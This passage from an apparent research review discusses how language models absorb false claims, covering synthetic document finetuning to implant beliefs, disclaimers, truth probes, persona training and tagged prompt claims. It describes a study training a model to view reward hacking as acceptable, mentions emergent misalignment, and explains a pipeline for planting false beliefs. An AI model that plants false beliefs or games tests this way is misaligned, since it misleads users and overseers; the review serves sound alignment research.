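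With more training, the explanations stopped answering the question. Asked to explain why Marseille was the capital of France, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote that it was planning a long weekend there and wanted tips on neighborhoods. This matches the style of the forum and social media posts in its training text, which suggests that the model was reproducing the passages as much as the claim. The damage does not seem to depend on the passages being false. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, this model's score fell from 0.53 to an average of 0.37 to 0.41 after training with false passages. Training without them lowered its score about as much, by 0.15 to 0.17 in the later stages. Churina and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the falsehoods, but for this model the narrowness of the training text is a more likely cause.

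Both experiments tested small models, which limits what they can show about larger current ones. The largest model in *Layer of Truth* has 7 billion parameters, and Bouleimen and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 8 billion, along with GPT-5-nano, the small version of GPT-5. The human results give a reason to expect larger models to behave differently. If knowledge does come before fluency, a model that knows more should be harder to sway by repeating a claim. But in *Layer of Truth*, the largest model gave the most false answers.

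A truth probe could help separate belief from wording. Researchers could fit one to facts that the new training text never mentions, then compare its scores for "The capital of France is Marseille" before and after training. If the score stayed low while "Marseille" became the more probable answer, the model would have learned to produce the claim without representing it as true. A higher score would be harder to interpret, because a signal like the one in Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer model would rise as soon as the model had learned to recall "Marseille". To rule that out, researchers would also have to test the probe on statements that follow from the claim but never appeared in training, such as "The capital of France is on the Mediterranean". How the training text presents the claim would also matter, because the false passages in *Layer of Truth* present their claims as true, but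 a passage can also repeat a claim to label it false.

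## Training on claims that are labelled false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on thousands of documents that give 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes, each opening with a warning that its contents are false. The model should go on recommending the usual 350°F if training stores a claim together with its asserted status, but switch to 450°F if training stores only the content. The experiment was part of *Believe It or Not*, a larger study of how to implant false claims and how to tell whether a model believes them.

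### How to implant a claim

The researchers used synthetic document finetuning, a method that Wang and others had described earlier the same year. They began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting evidence and consequences. A language model used this description to list types of document that such a world might contain, such as textbooks and news articles, and then proposed, wrote and revised specific documents of each type. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers put a short tag at the top of every document, mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained a chat model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to predict all the text except the tag.

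The tag and the web pages teach the model to raise the subject of the claim mostly after the tag. Without them, a model with an implanted claim about an ALS drug might mention the drug in advice on careers in health policy. Even with both, the model still gives the false answer when someone asks.

The documents need to be varied. When Slocum and colleagues instead trained a model on paraphrases of the original description, it gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as a model trained on varied documents, but it used the claim much less in indirect tasks.

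They implanted 24 claims, usually one per model, in four classes. (A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its original training text ends.)

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Events before the cutoff | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution. |
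| Events after the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime failed in December 2024. |

How strongly training makes a model treat a claim as true depends on how plausible the claim was to the model beforehand. On most tests, the probability the original model gave the false answer accounts for about 60% of the variation in this effect between claims.

### Whether the model believes it

Slocum and colleagues look for three signs that a model believes a claim: it uses the claim in other tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the same way it represents genuine knowledge.

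To test the first, they had the model with the cake claim write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth. The trained models used their implanted claims in all three kinds of task, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. So did models that had the claim only in their prompt. Directly editing the weights that link a subject to an answer worked poorly.

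Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had the models look for errors in text containing the claim, and debate a second model that argued against it. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while trained models mostly kept it, except for some egregious claims. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model could evidently still produce the right answer, but whether it did depended on the task.

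The claims also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the documents were all in English. In *Layer of Truth*, false answers learned in English did not carry over to Russian. The models in that study were much smaller and their training text was narrower, and either difference could explain why the results differ.

A model that was only pretending to believe a claim might pass many of these tests. When Slocum and colleagues prompted a model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on direct questions but much worse when told to scrutinize its answers. They take this as evidence that the trained models are not pretending. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is more cautious. It notes that a model with an implanted belief might still be role-playing, and that checking whether the belief has taken hold is about as hard as finding out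 what an unmodified model believes.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) suggests that a claim can also pass such tests without affecting the model in every way a belief would. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem) as acceptable. The model endorsed this view in direct questions, related tasks and debates. They then rewarded it for hacking coding tests, which is known to make models behave badly in other ways. Telling a model during this training that hacking is acceptable prevents the wider bad behaviour, so a model that already believed it should have been protected. Instead, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not seen the documents. The implanted view is a value judgement, so the result may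 not apply to factual claims, such as those about ovens.

### What truth probes detect

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues fitted a probe to 200 true and false answers about everyday categories, such as whether something is a company or a plant. They then applied it to two statements about each implanted claim, one false and one true. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false. This usually happened, except with the most egregious claims.

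This result does not separate truth from familiarity, because thousands of documents had also made the false answers familiar. A signal that only counted how often a claim occurs in all the training text would not drop for the true answer, which is still as common in the original text. But a signal that compares a statement with what the model now recalls, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer model, would reverse for both the true and the false answer. So would a signal of which answer the model gives a higher probability. The probe also gave reversed results for prompted models, although those models readily abandoned the claims. It seems to track the answer a model is currently inclined to give, whether or not the model would keep that answer when challenged.

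Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They fitted a probe to 59 of the 60 subjects, with the real truth values as labels, and tested it on the remaining one. Without the implanted true claims, the probe could find the false ones just by detecting traces of the synthetic documents.

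This probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but it misclassified all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. Slocum and colleagues describe these misclassified claims as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. The test doesn't establish this, because it shows only that a direction learned from 59 subjects failed on the sixtieth. Another direction might still have separated that claim from true ones.

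A probe that detects an implanted claim does not show that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder and found that the probe's direction overlaps with features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but also with features for what is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents use words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may be detecting this difference. When asked whether it has any surprising beliefs, a model often states the implanted claim. It apparently learned something about how the documents presented the claim, as well as the claim itself.

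### Documents that announce they are false

In the label experiments, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the claim and listed what was wrong with it. A third version called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

The disclaimers weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in other claims. Yet when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily found the disclaimers and concluded that the documents were false. In people, by contrast, a clear "false" label can remove the illusory truth effect.

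Framing the task as pretence had a very different effect. Here the training text consisted of conversations in which a system prompt set out the claims, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. When Slocum and colleagues later removed the prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. They also tried disclaimers in conversations and pretence in documents:

| | Documents | Conversations |
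|---|---|---|
| **Notice that the content is false** | Weakens egregious claims only | Weakens egregious claims only |
| **Instruction to pretend it is true** | Blocks egregious claims and weakens others on a harder test | Blocks all classes of claim |

The instruction to pretend therefore matters more than the format, but it works fully only in conversations.

Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations for why the notices fail. The model may not use its ability to recognize a disclaimer during training, or it may recognize that the content is false and store it as true anyway. To test which is right, researchers could record the model's activations on the same document with and without the label, and apply a truth probe to the claim in both. If the scores are the same, the model is not applying the disclaimer to the claim. If the labelled claim scores lower but training still implants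 it, the model has recognized the claim as false but stored it as true.

A further possibility is that nothing in the training text rewards the model for tying the claim to the label. Two rules fit the labelled documents equally well:

| Text the model has to predict | Rule: always 450°F | Rule: 450°F only after a disclaimer | Occurs in this training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled document about cakes | 450°F | 450°F | Thousands of times |
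| Unlabelled text about cakes | 450°F | 350°F | Rarely, if at all |

Only unlabelled text about cakes would favor the second rule, and the web pages in the training mix presumably contain little of it. The model's behavior with the short tag at the top of each document supports this explanation. The model did learn to bring up the subject mainly after the tag, and the training text showed that difference, since tagged documents are about the subject and untagged web pages are not.

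Slocum and colleagues suggest that training a model to give false answers as a pretence changes a part of the model used for role-play and leaves its ordinary answers alone. A simpler explanation is that a chat model told to pretend can already give the false answers by following the prompt, so training has little to change. The longer disclaimer also included the claim, but it did not tell the model to use the claim in its answers. If this explanation is right, the model should predict the false answers well from the start of training when the prompt tells it to pretend, and badly when the text has only a disclaimer.

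### Markers that predict something

A label that has been useful before can affect what a model learns. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) showed this with made-up names for famous people. Each definition in the training text consists of a tag, a made-up name and a real one. The tag is one of two random strings of letters, which we can call R (reliable) and U (unreliable).

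| Stage | Definition | What the questions and answers in the training text imply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R xyz Cleopatra | xyz was a queen, which fits Cleopatra |
| 1 | U abc Socrates | abc lived in the UK, which does not fit Socrates |
| 2 | R bgn Darwin | Nothing: the text has no questions about bgn |
| 2 | U qwe Curie | Nothing: the text has no questions about qwe |

In the first stage, only definitions tagged R, not those tagged U, help the model predict answers elsewhere in the training text. The second stage contains only new definitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model what bgn and qwe did. If training stores content regardless of the tag, the model should be equally good at treating bgn as Darwin and qwe as Curie.

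Pythia-2.8B did better on names defined with tag R than on those defined with tag U. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions, and the model predicted both kinds of definition equally well during training. It had learned to absorb more from definitions tagged R, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning. When each tag was right half the time in the first stage, the model stopped distinguishing between them. When the tags were right 95% of the time, it followed them even in the exceptions, absorbing wrong definitions tagged R more than right ones tagged U.

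Despite the marker, the model absorbed some of the unreliable definitions too. When asked directly who a name referred to, it did best with definitions carrying a third tag that it had never seen, a result that Krasheninnikov and colleagues cannot explain.

They suggest two mechanisms that could work together. In the first, early training leaves the weights in a state where learning a definition with tag R improves answers to questions about that name more than learning one with tag U does. They found evidence for this by comparing the weight changes that a definition and its questions would each produce. The changes were more alike for tag R, even before the model had trained on those definitions. In the second mechanism, the model stores the two kinds of definition in slightly different places and learns to retrieve only the useful kind.

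Neither mechanism requires the model to remember that a definition was unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fitted a probe to the model's activations while it answered questions about a name, to test whether the activations showed which tag the definition had carried. The probe succeeded when the tag came after the name in the definition, but failed when the tag came before it. This fits a known weakness of language models, which often learn to get from A to B without learning to get from B to A, so a model given a name can recall what came after it in training but not necessarily what came before.

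Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers came before the claim and appeared on every document, so they could not help the model predict which claims would be consistent with the rest of the text. The same reasoning may explain why it made no difference whether the synthetic documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Li, Cao and colleagues' models did favor newspaper-style biographies, but their training text contained conflicting versions of the same facts. As *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out, ordinary training text comes without information about its source, so a model has to judge sources mostly by style.

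If this explanation is right, a label should affect a model more after it trains on many labelled claims whose truth matters elsewhere in the text. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to do the opposite and accept whatever a marker contains. The model acted on new claims in 9% of its answers before training, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after 10,000. They also included true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the marker as a sign of falsehood.

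### False statements, corrections and later decisions

Researchers can also try to undo a false claim by training on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers* after training eight models on 1,000 false sentences for each country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they gave other copies of the models the same amount of training on true sentences.

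A guessing game measured the effect on the model's decisions. A fixed program has eight cards, each with a city on it, and asks the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" It then picks the card that best fits the answers. Four of the seven questions list either Paris or the false capital, Berlin, but not both, so a model that consistently treated Berlin as the capital would lead the program to pick Berlin.

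| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | False capital picked in the game (after true training) | True capital picked in the game (after true training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 21.3% (6.9%) | 34.4% (56.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 2.8% (1.1%) | 88.4% (95.8%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 13.4% (3.1%) | 61.7% (88.1%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 2.7% (0.3%) | 96.1% (99.4%) |

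After training, Llama almost always preferred "Berlin" to end the sentence, but most of its answers in the game still pointed to Paris. It had learned a new way to complete certain sentences more than a new fact. The training sentences followed only a few templates, and Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that such uniform text produces shallow learning. In at least some runs, the training text also contained 465 true sentences about each capital.

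None of the false sentences carried a label. Tian and Rizoiu tried to correct a small Qwen model that had learned false capitals by training it on the true ones. When the false sentences had replaced the true ones in the earlier training, the corrected model preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of the games, slightly below chance. Models that had never learned the falsehoods won 88.4% after the same further training. The corrected model answered "true" about half the time whatever the question, so it had mostly lost the ability to answer this kind of question. Its losses don't point to a hidden false belief, because the program picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games. When the false sentences had been added to the true ones, the corrected model still won 82.7% of the games.

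Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police said that 183 people had faced legal action, of whom 24 were charged with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the posts, a small Qwen model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of its 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183. When asked how many people were charged, the model reported 183 less often as training went on, but most of its answers still exceeded thresholds of 50 and 100, so decisions based on those answers stayed wrong.

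They then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" produced claims of arson arrests in 58% of answers when the number was 24 and 67% when it was 183. Passages about charges over "alleged" deliberately lit fires produced no such claims, and at least half of the models' answers still described people as charged over alleged offences. A qualification can therefore survive training when it is part of the claim's own wording. But the models may only have been repeating a phrase, without representing the allegation as unproven.

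### Neighbouring beliefs

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested whether implanting a claim also raises a truth probe's scores for statements that follow from the claim. It used two Llama-3 models and mean-difference probes. After implanting each of three claims, it compared the probe's scores for 20 statements that the claim makes more likely and their negations. For example, if a new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024, schools are more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

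| Implanted claim | Model | Claim itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes need unusual methods | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic varies by place | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The negations share almost all their words with the related statements, so both should have risen if training had only made the topic familiar. The negations never rose. For arithmetic, the related statements and their negations moved clearly in opposite directions in both models. This is fairly good evidence that the probe detected more than a familiar topic, although the synthetic documents may have mentioned some of the related statements outright. In the larger model, the other two claims rose, but their related statements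 did not.

The probe also became worse at separating ordinary truths from falsehoods. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The false content may not be the cause, because training on mathematics problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, though training on everyday conversations left it unchanged. Synthetic documents about true claims would be a better comparison, since they would differ from the documents about false claims only in their content.

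### Storing the label

The disclaimer experiments show that a model can absorb a plausible claim from text even if it would recognize the text as false when asked, but they do not show what happened to the disclaimer. The model might have lost it, or stored "documents like this are false" without connecting that to its answers about cakes. Slocum and colleagues asked some models trained without disclaimers to name a false claim from their recent training. Some could, but they named the same claim about as often when asked for a true one, so they were recalling the subject and not its truth value. These questions would be more informative after training with disclaimers, because a model that had stored the label should name the claim more often when asked for a false one than when asked for a true one.

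For plausible claims, the model gave the false answer once the notice was no longer present, which fits the view drawn from Spinoza that acceptance is the default. The notice had some effect on egregious claims, perhaps because they contradicted what the model already knew.

However, after a notice at the top of a document, every line still has the form of an assertion. A sentence such as "It is false that cakes bake at 450°F" contains the denial itself, and there is much less evidence about how training on such sentences affects a model. In a small side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not". The model learned more from "is" on questions about whom a name referred to, but not on questions about facts such as where the person had lived. It may have learned too little from either kind of sentence for a difference to show up in its answers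 about those facts.

The probe results suggest testing whether the label's position matters. A model answering a question about cakes starts from the subject, so it should recall a label that follows the subject more easily than one that precedes it. Researchers could train models on the same documents with the label at the top, at the end, or inside every sentence that states the claim. If position matters, the versions with later labels should implant the claim less strongly.

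## How context changes the truth signal

A label on a model's training documents may no longer have any effect when someone later asks the model about cakes, but a label in the prompt is still part of the input when the model processes the claim. A prompt can deny a claim, suppose it or have a character assert it. A truth probe might then be tracking whether the claim is true, whether it is true according to the text so far, or whether it is likely to come next in that text. The third is a kind of familiarity, because it depends on how expected the wording is in context. The three mostly agree for isolated statements, but earlier text can make them differ.

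| Earlier text | Statement | True? | True according to the text? | Likely to come next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In this novel, Paris is in Chad." | "Paris is in Chad." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "It is a mistake to think that Paris is in Chad." | "Paris is in Chad." | No | No | More than before, since models tend to repeat earlier words |
| A line of random letters | "Paris is in France." | Yes | The text does not settle it | Perhaps less than before |

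### Premises that support or contradict a statement

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put a premise before a hypothesis and checked whether a probe's score for the hypothesis changed as it should. Some hypotheses describe a picture the model cannot see, such as "The children are wet" after the premise "Four children are playing in some water". Others are right and wrong answers to school science questions. For example, the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter contradict the answer that New York's shortest days come in June. Every sentence ends in "is correct" or "is incorrect", so the researchers could affirm or deny it by changing one word.

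Let $p(h)$ be the probe's score for a hypothesis on its own and $p(h;q)$ its score after an affirmed premise. The premise effect is the difference:

$$\mathrm{PE}=p(h;q)-p(h)$$

An irrelevant premise $q'$ should have no effect, so Schouten and colleagues measure the error as

$$\frac{|p(h;q')-p(h)|}{|\mathrm{PE}|}$$

If the real premise raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8 and a line of random letters lowers it to 0.35, the error is 0.15/0.3, or 0.5. For a denied premise, a change in the score counts as error only if it is in the same direction as the change from the affirmed premise. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with logistic regression probes, some fitted to hypotheses alone and some to hypotheses that followed an affirmed premise.

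| Hypotheses | Probe fitted | Random letters | Unrelated premise | Denied premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science answers | without premises | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Science answers | with premises | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Pictures | without premises | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 |
| Pictures | with premises | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The probes do respond to premises, even those fitted without any. With such a probe, right science answers scored 0.78 on average after affirmed premises and 0.59 after denied ones, while wrong answers scored 0.24 and 0.41. But for these probes a line of gibberish moved the score about as far as a real premise did. Fitting the probe with premises roughly halved the error from gibberish without removing it, and the 13-billion-parameter model did not do consistently better. (The ratios make the problem look worse for hypotheses that the real premise barely moves, because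 they divide by a small number.)

The last column, which covers denied premises, has the strangest results. A model could sensibly accept the denial, which would give a value near 0, or ignore it and rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, which would give a value near 1. Ignoring the denial makes sense for the science premises, which are true and which the model may well have learned, but for the pictures it has only the text to go on. The probes showed roughly the opposite pattern. They followed the denial for science and mostly ignored it for pictures, so a description marked "incorrect" still made "The children are wet" look truer. We would expect this if the probes were partly picking up which sentences go together. However, the two prompts are also worded differently, and someone who calls a description of a picture incorrect may be objecting to only one detail.

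Training OLMo-7B to follow instructions also made probe scores in its later layers depend more on whether the premise was affirmed or denied. Schouten and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. They found no layer where a probe judged hypotheses better than chance and was unaffected by the premise. Such a layer would have been the natural place to look for a truth signal that doesn't depend on context.

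Another experiment tested whether the model uses the truth value it assigns to a premise. It shifted the activations of affirmed premises in Llama-2-13B towards "false" along each probe's direction, without changing the text. Hypotheses that the premise supported then scored lower, and those it contradicted scored higher. If the shift had simply carried over to later tokens, both would have scored lower, so this is good evidence that the model combines the premise's position on the truth direction with how the two sentences are related. The effect was modest, at most about 10 percentage points, and most of a premise's influence on a hypothesis may come through other mechanisms.

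### Rotation and rescaling

If the same statement has a different score in context, the model may have moved the statement along a fixed truth direction, or the direction itself may have changed. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured changes of the second kind in four models with about 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model which answer to give about a statement, once supporting it and once refuting it, and saved the activations just before it answered. Subtracting the run with the false answer from the run with the true one gives what they call a truth vector. They did this with and without a relevant text in the prompt, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis, and compared the two vectors $\mathbf{v}_{\text{c}}$ (with context) and $\mathbf{v}_{\text{nc}}$ (without) by their angle and relative magnitude:

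$$\theta=\arccos\frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{c}}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{nc}}}{|\mathbf{v}_{\text{c}}|\,|\mathbf{v}_{\text{nc}}|},\qquad m=\frac{|\mathbf{v}_{\text{c}}|^2}{|\mathbf{v}_{\text{nc}}|^2}$$

Suppose the activations have two dimensions. Without context, they are at (0, 0) for the false answer and (2, 0) for the true answer, so the truth vector is (2, 0). With context, they are at (1, 1) and (3, 3), so the vector is (2, 2). Context has rotated the vector by 45 degrees and made it 1.41 times as long. The relative magnitude is 8/4, or 2, because the formula squares the lengths.

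In all four models, the two vectors were almost at right angles in the early layers and much closer in direction in the middle layers. After that, the angle stayed about the same or grew again, depending on the text. It never reached zero. Relative magnitude in the last layer averaged between 0.85 and 1.34 across models and datasets and was usually above 1, so context tended to move the two answers somewhat further apart.

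To test whether relevance matters, Adarsh and colleagues replaced the relevant text with random letters, random words, grammatical nonsense, Wikipedia paragraphs or the text belonging to another statement in the same dataset. Using text from another statement is the most demanding comparison because it keeps the style and subject area. The table shows how much more the relevant text rotated the vector than text from another statement did, then the difference in relative magnitude between the two.

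| Model | Political fact-checks | Text that contradicts what models know | Text that agrees with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | +18.5°, +0.01 | +12.5°, −0.03 | +0.1°, +0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +13.5°, −0.03 | +13.0°, +0.21 | −10.3°, +0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.5°, +0.10 | −0.8°, +0.09 | −9.1°, +0.14 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +0.4°, +0.14 | +2.0°, +0.23 | −1.8°, +0.15 |

Adarsh and colleagues conclude that larger models represent relevance mainly by rotating the vector and smaller ones by lengthening it, perhaps because smaller models have fewer dimensions available for separate directions. Four models from four families are weak evidence for an effect of size, and Llama shows the largest change in magnitude in the table. Conflict seems to matter as much as relevance. In Llama, a relevant text that agreed with the model's prior knowledge rotated the vector less than a mismatched text did.

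A more basic problem with reading these results as facts about truth is that, as with Vicidomini's truth axis, swapping the true and false labels would not change the measurements. The swap would reverse both vectors but leave their angle and lengths the same. The two measures describe how context changes the gap between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. In a separate experiment that does depend on the labels, Adarsh and colleagues averaged over many statements to get a direction from false to true. Pushing activations along it usually reversed every answer in three of the four models. This shows that the direction can control an answer the model is about to give, but not that context rotates a representation of truth.

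### Playing a historical character

A model playing Charles Darwin may say that an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. The character alone makes this claim likely, even if nobody in the conversation has asserted it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether a truth probe's scores change along with the character. It uses 15 historical personas, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. Ten are real people and five are types, such as an Athenian chronicler.

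For each persona, they compared two kinds of statement that are false today. Era-believed statements are ones the person would probably have accepted, as Darwin would have accepted the aether. Era-false statements cover similar topics, but the person would have rejected them. A probe that tracks only truth value should treat both kinds alike, whatever character the model is playing.

Sturgeon and colleagues induced the personas in four ways. The lightest was a prompt describing the character's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge. In the second, the prompt contained up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life but not their name. In the third, they trained the model on 300 answers written in character. The fourth, Open Character Training, starts with a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit this description,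 then trains the model on the character's descriptions of itself.

The description in the prompt was enough to make the model identify as the character every time. It also lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement. At layer 30, simple facts that hold in any era lost 2.38 points and era-false statements lost 1.88, but era-believed statements lost only 0.91. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference between the last two figures a protection gap, and they found one with all four methods.

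The character accounts for only part of the gap. Llama's gap was 0.88 with biographical facts from its own persona, 0.67 with facts from the lives of the other personas, and about a third of a point with encyclopedia facts. Most of the other personas also belong to the past, so their facts may be enough to make a text look old. The smaller Qwen 3 8B showed no protection with either the other personas' facts or encyclopedia facts.

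Scores on a scale from 0 (the average false statement) to 1 (the average true one) better show how far training moved the model. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues included a model with emergent misalignment, which is general bad behavior caused by narrow training on harmful material, in this case bad medical advice. The change in this model's row is for falsehoods that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while its other two figures cover a wider range of false claims.

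| Training | Change in probe score | Stands by the false claim when challenged | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on in-character answers, the model talked like Darwin but gave up most of his mistaken beliefs when someone questioned them, often while staying in character. Open Character Training changed the model more deeply, making it deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. But the probe scores for those truths fell only when Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to the trained model.

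The models were more likely to stand by an era-believed statement if the probe scored it higher. They stood by about 7% of those that scored one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those that scored one above.

Sturgeon and colleagues also asked whether the truth probe might just be detecting what the persona would endorse. A second probe separated era-believed from era-false statements with 95% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). But a low cosine can be misleading when activations vary in only a few dimensions, as Ying and colleagues showed for other truth probes, so the truth probe's own scores are better evidence. Its average score was −1.10 for era-believed statements, −0.97 for era-false ones and +0.41 for claims that were accepted then and remain true. Old books state many of the era-believed claims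 as fact, so a signal that increased with the number of past assertions should have been higher for them than for the era-false ones. However, nobody counted how often either kind appears in the training text, and recent writing may mention the aether mostly to reject it.

Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probe may track coherence or the likelihood of a statement instead of belief. The protection gap supports this caution, because a prompt about Darwin makes a sentence about the aether more likely than one that Darwin would have found absurd, so a probe of likelihood would produce the same gap. The small change after training on answers in character is evidence against the likelihood explanation, since that training made the model much more likely to say such things. They could test the two explanations by measuring each statement's perplexity with and without the persona, and checking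 whether the gap disappears among statements whose perplexity changed by the same amount.

### Claims the prompt presents as facts

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept any claim placed inside a tag. They wanted the model to treat the claim like something it had learned in ordinary training. Each training example put a tagged claim at the start of the prompt, followed by a synthetic document like those of Slocum and colleagues. They also mixed in ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag, so that the model's behavior would not change in those cases.

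Ordinary prompting already gets a model to go along with many false claims. In one comparison by Sutradhar and Roger, the original Qwen3-8B followed the claim in 30% of its answers, but it did so without mentioning where the claim came from in only 8%. Sutradhar and Roger count an answer as belief only if it follows the claim without mentioning the source. After training on 40 claims, with 500 documents each, the model followed new claims in 57% of its answers, and in 32% it did so without mentioning the source. A trained model that read in its tag that Bill Gates had founded Apple in 1995 wrote in its reasoning that it "remembered" this, and used that date to work out the company's age.

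Sutradhar and Roger next tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for acting on the claim and never naming its source. This raised the belief rate further, but they acknowledge that a model can learn not to name a source without believing the claim any more than before. Some test questions also asked for an answer "based on this account", which a model can give correctly even if it regards the account as fiction.

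In a stricter test, the model was told twice that it was wrong, the second time with citations to authoritative references. The original model still asserted the false claim at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model and 55% for the model with reinforcement learning. Models each trained on documents about a single claim kept asserting it even more often.

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens to test whether the model internally represented the claim as false. This refinement of the logit lens estimates which words an activation in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce. They applied it at the end of the tag and counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken".

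| Model | Claim in the tag | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained to accept tagged claims | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept tagged claims | False | 0.013 |
| Trained on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |

The trained model seems not to flag tagged falsehoods at all. But the lens detects words the model is inclined towards, so it could miss a claim that the model represents as false without leaning towards the word "false". Training also lowered the count for untagged false statements in the system prompt, from 1.74 in the original model to just over 0.3. The trained model could still tell real things from invented ones fairly well, and better than models trained on one claim could.

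It would be a stretch to say that the model believes the tagged claims, because Sutradhar and Roger chose their training settings to make it accept a claim only when the tag contains it. A person who believed that Bill Gates founded Apple would still believe it after putting down the page that said so. The effect may also be weaker in more capable models. In the largest model they tried (27 billion parameters), acceptance rose to about 90%, but the share of answers that accepted the claim without citing the prompt stayed at or below 20%.

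### True, true in the text, or next in the text

Evidence for a "true according to this text" signal comes from work on passages and summaries as well as on premises and tags. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* separates factual correctness from faithfulness to a passage in the prompt. An answer that repeats a passage's mistake is faithful but wrong. Probes trained on plain facts also worked on answers about a supplied passage and on summaries. However, passages and news articles are mostly true, so an answer or summary that is faithful to them is usually factually correct too. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) fitted a direction to whether a source text supports each part of a summary. In Gemma-2-9B, this direction reached an F1 score of 0.98 on news summaries, but only 0.70 on a synthetic test built around contradictions.

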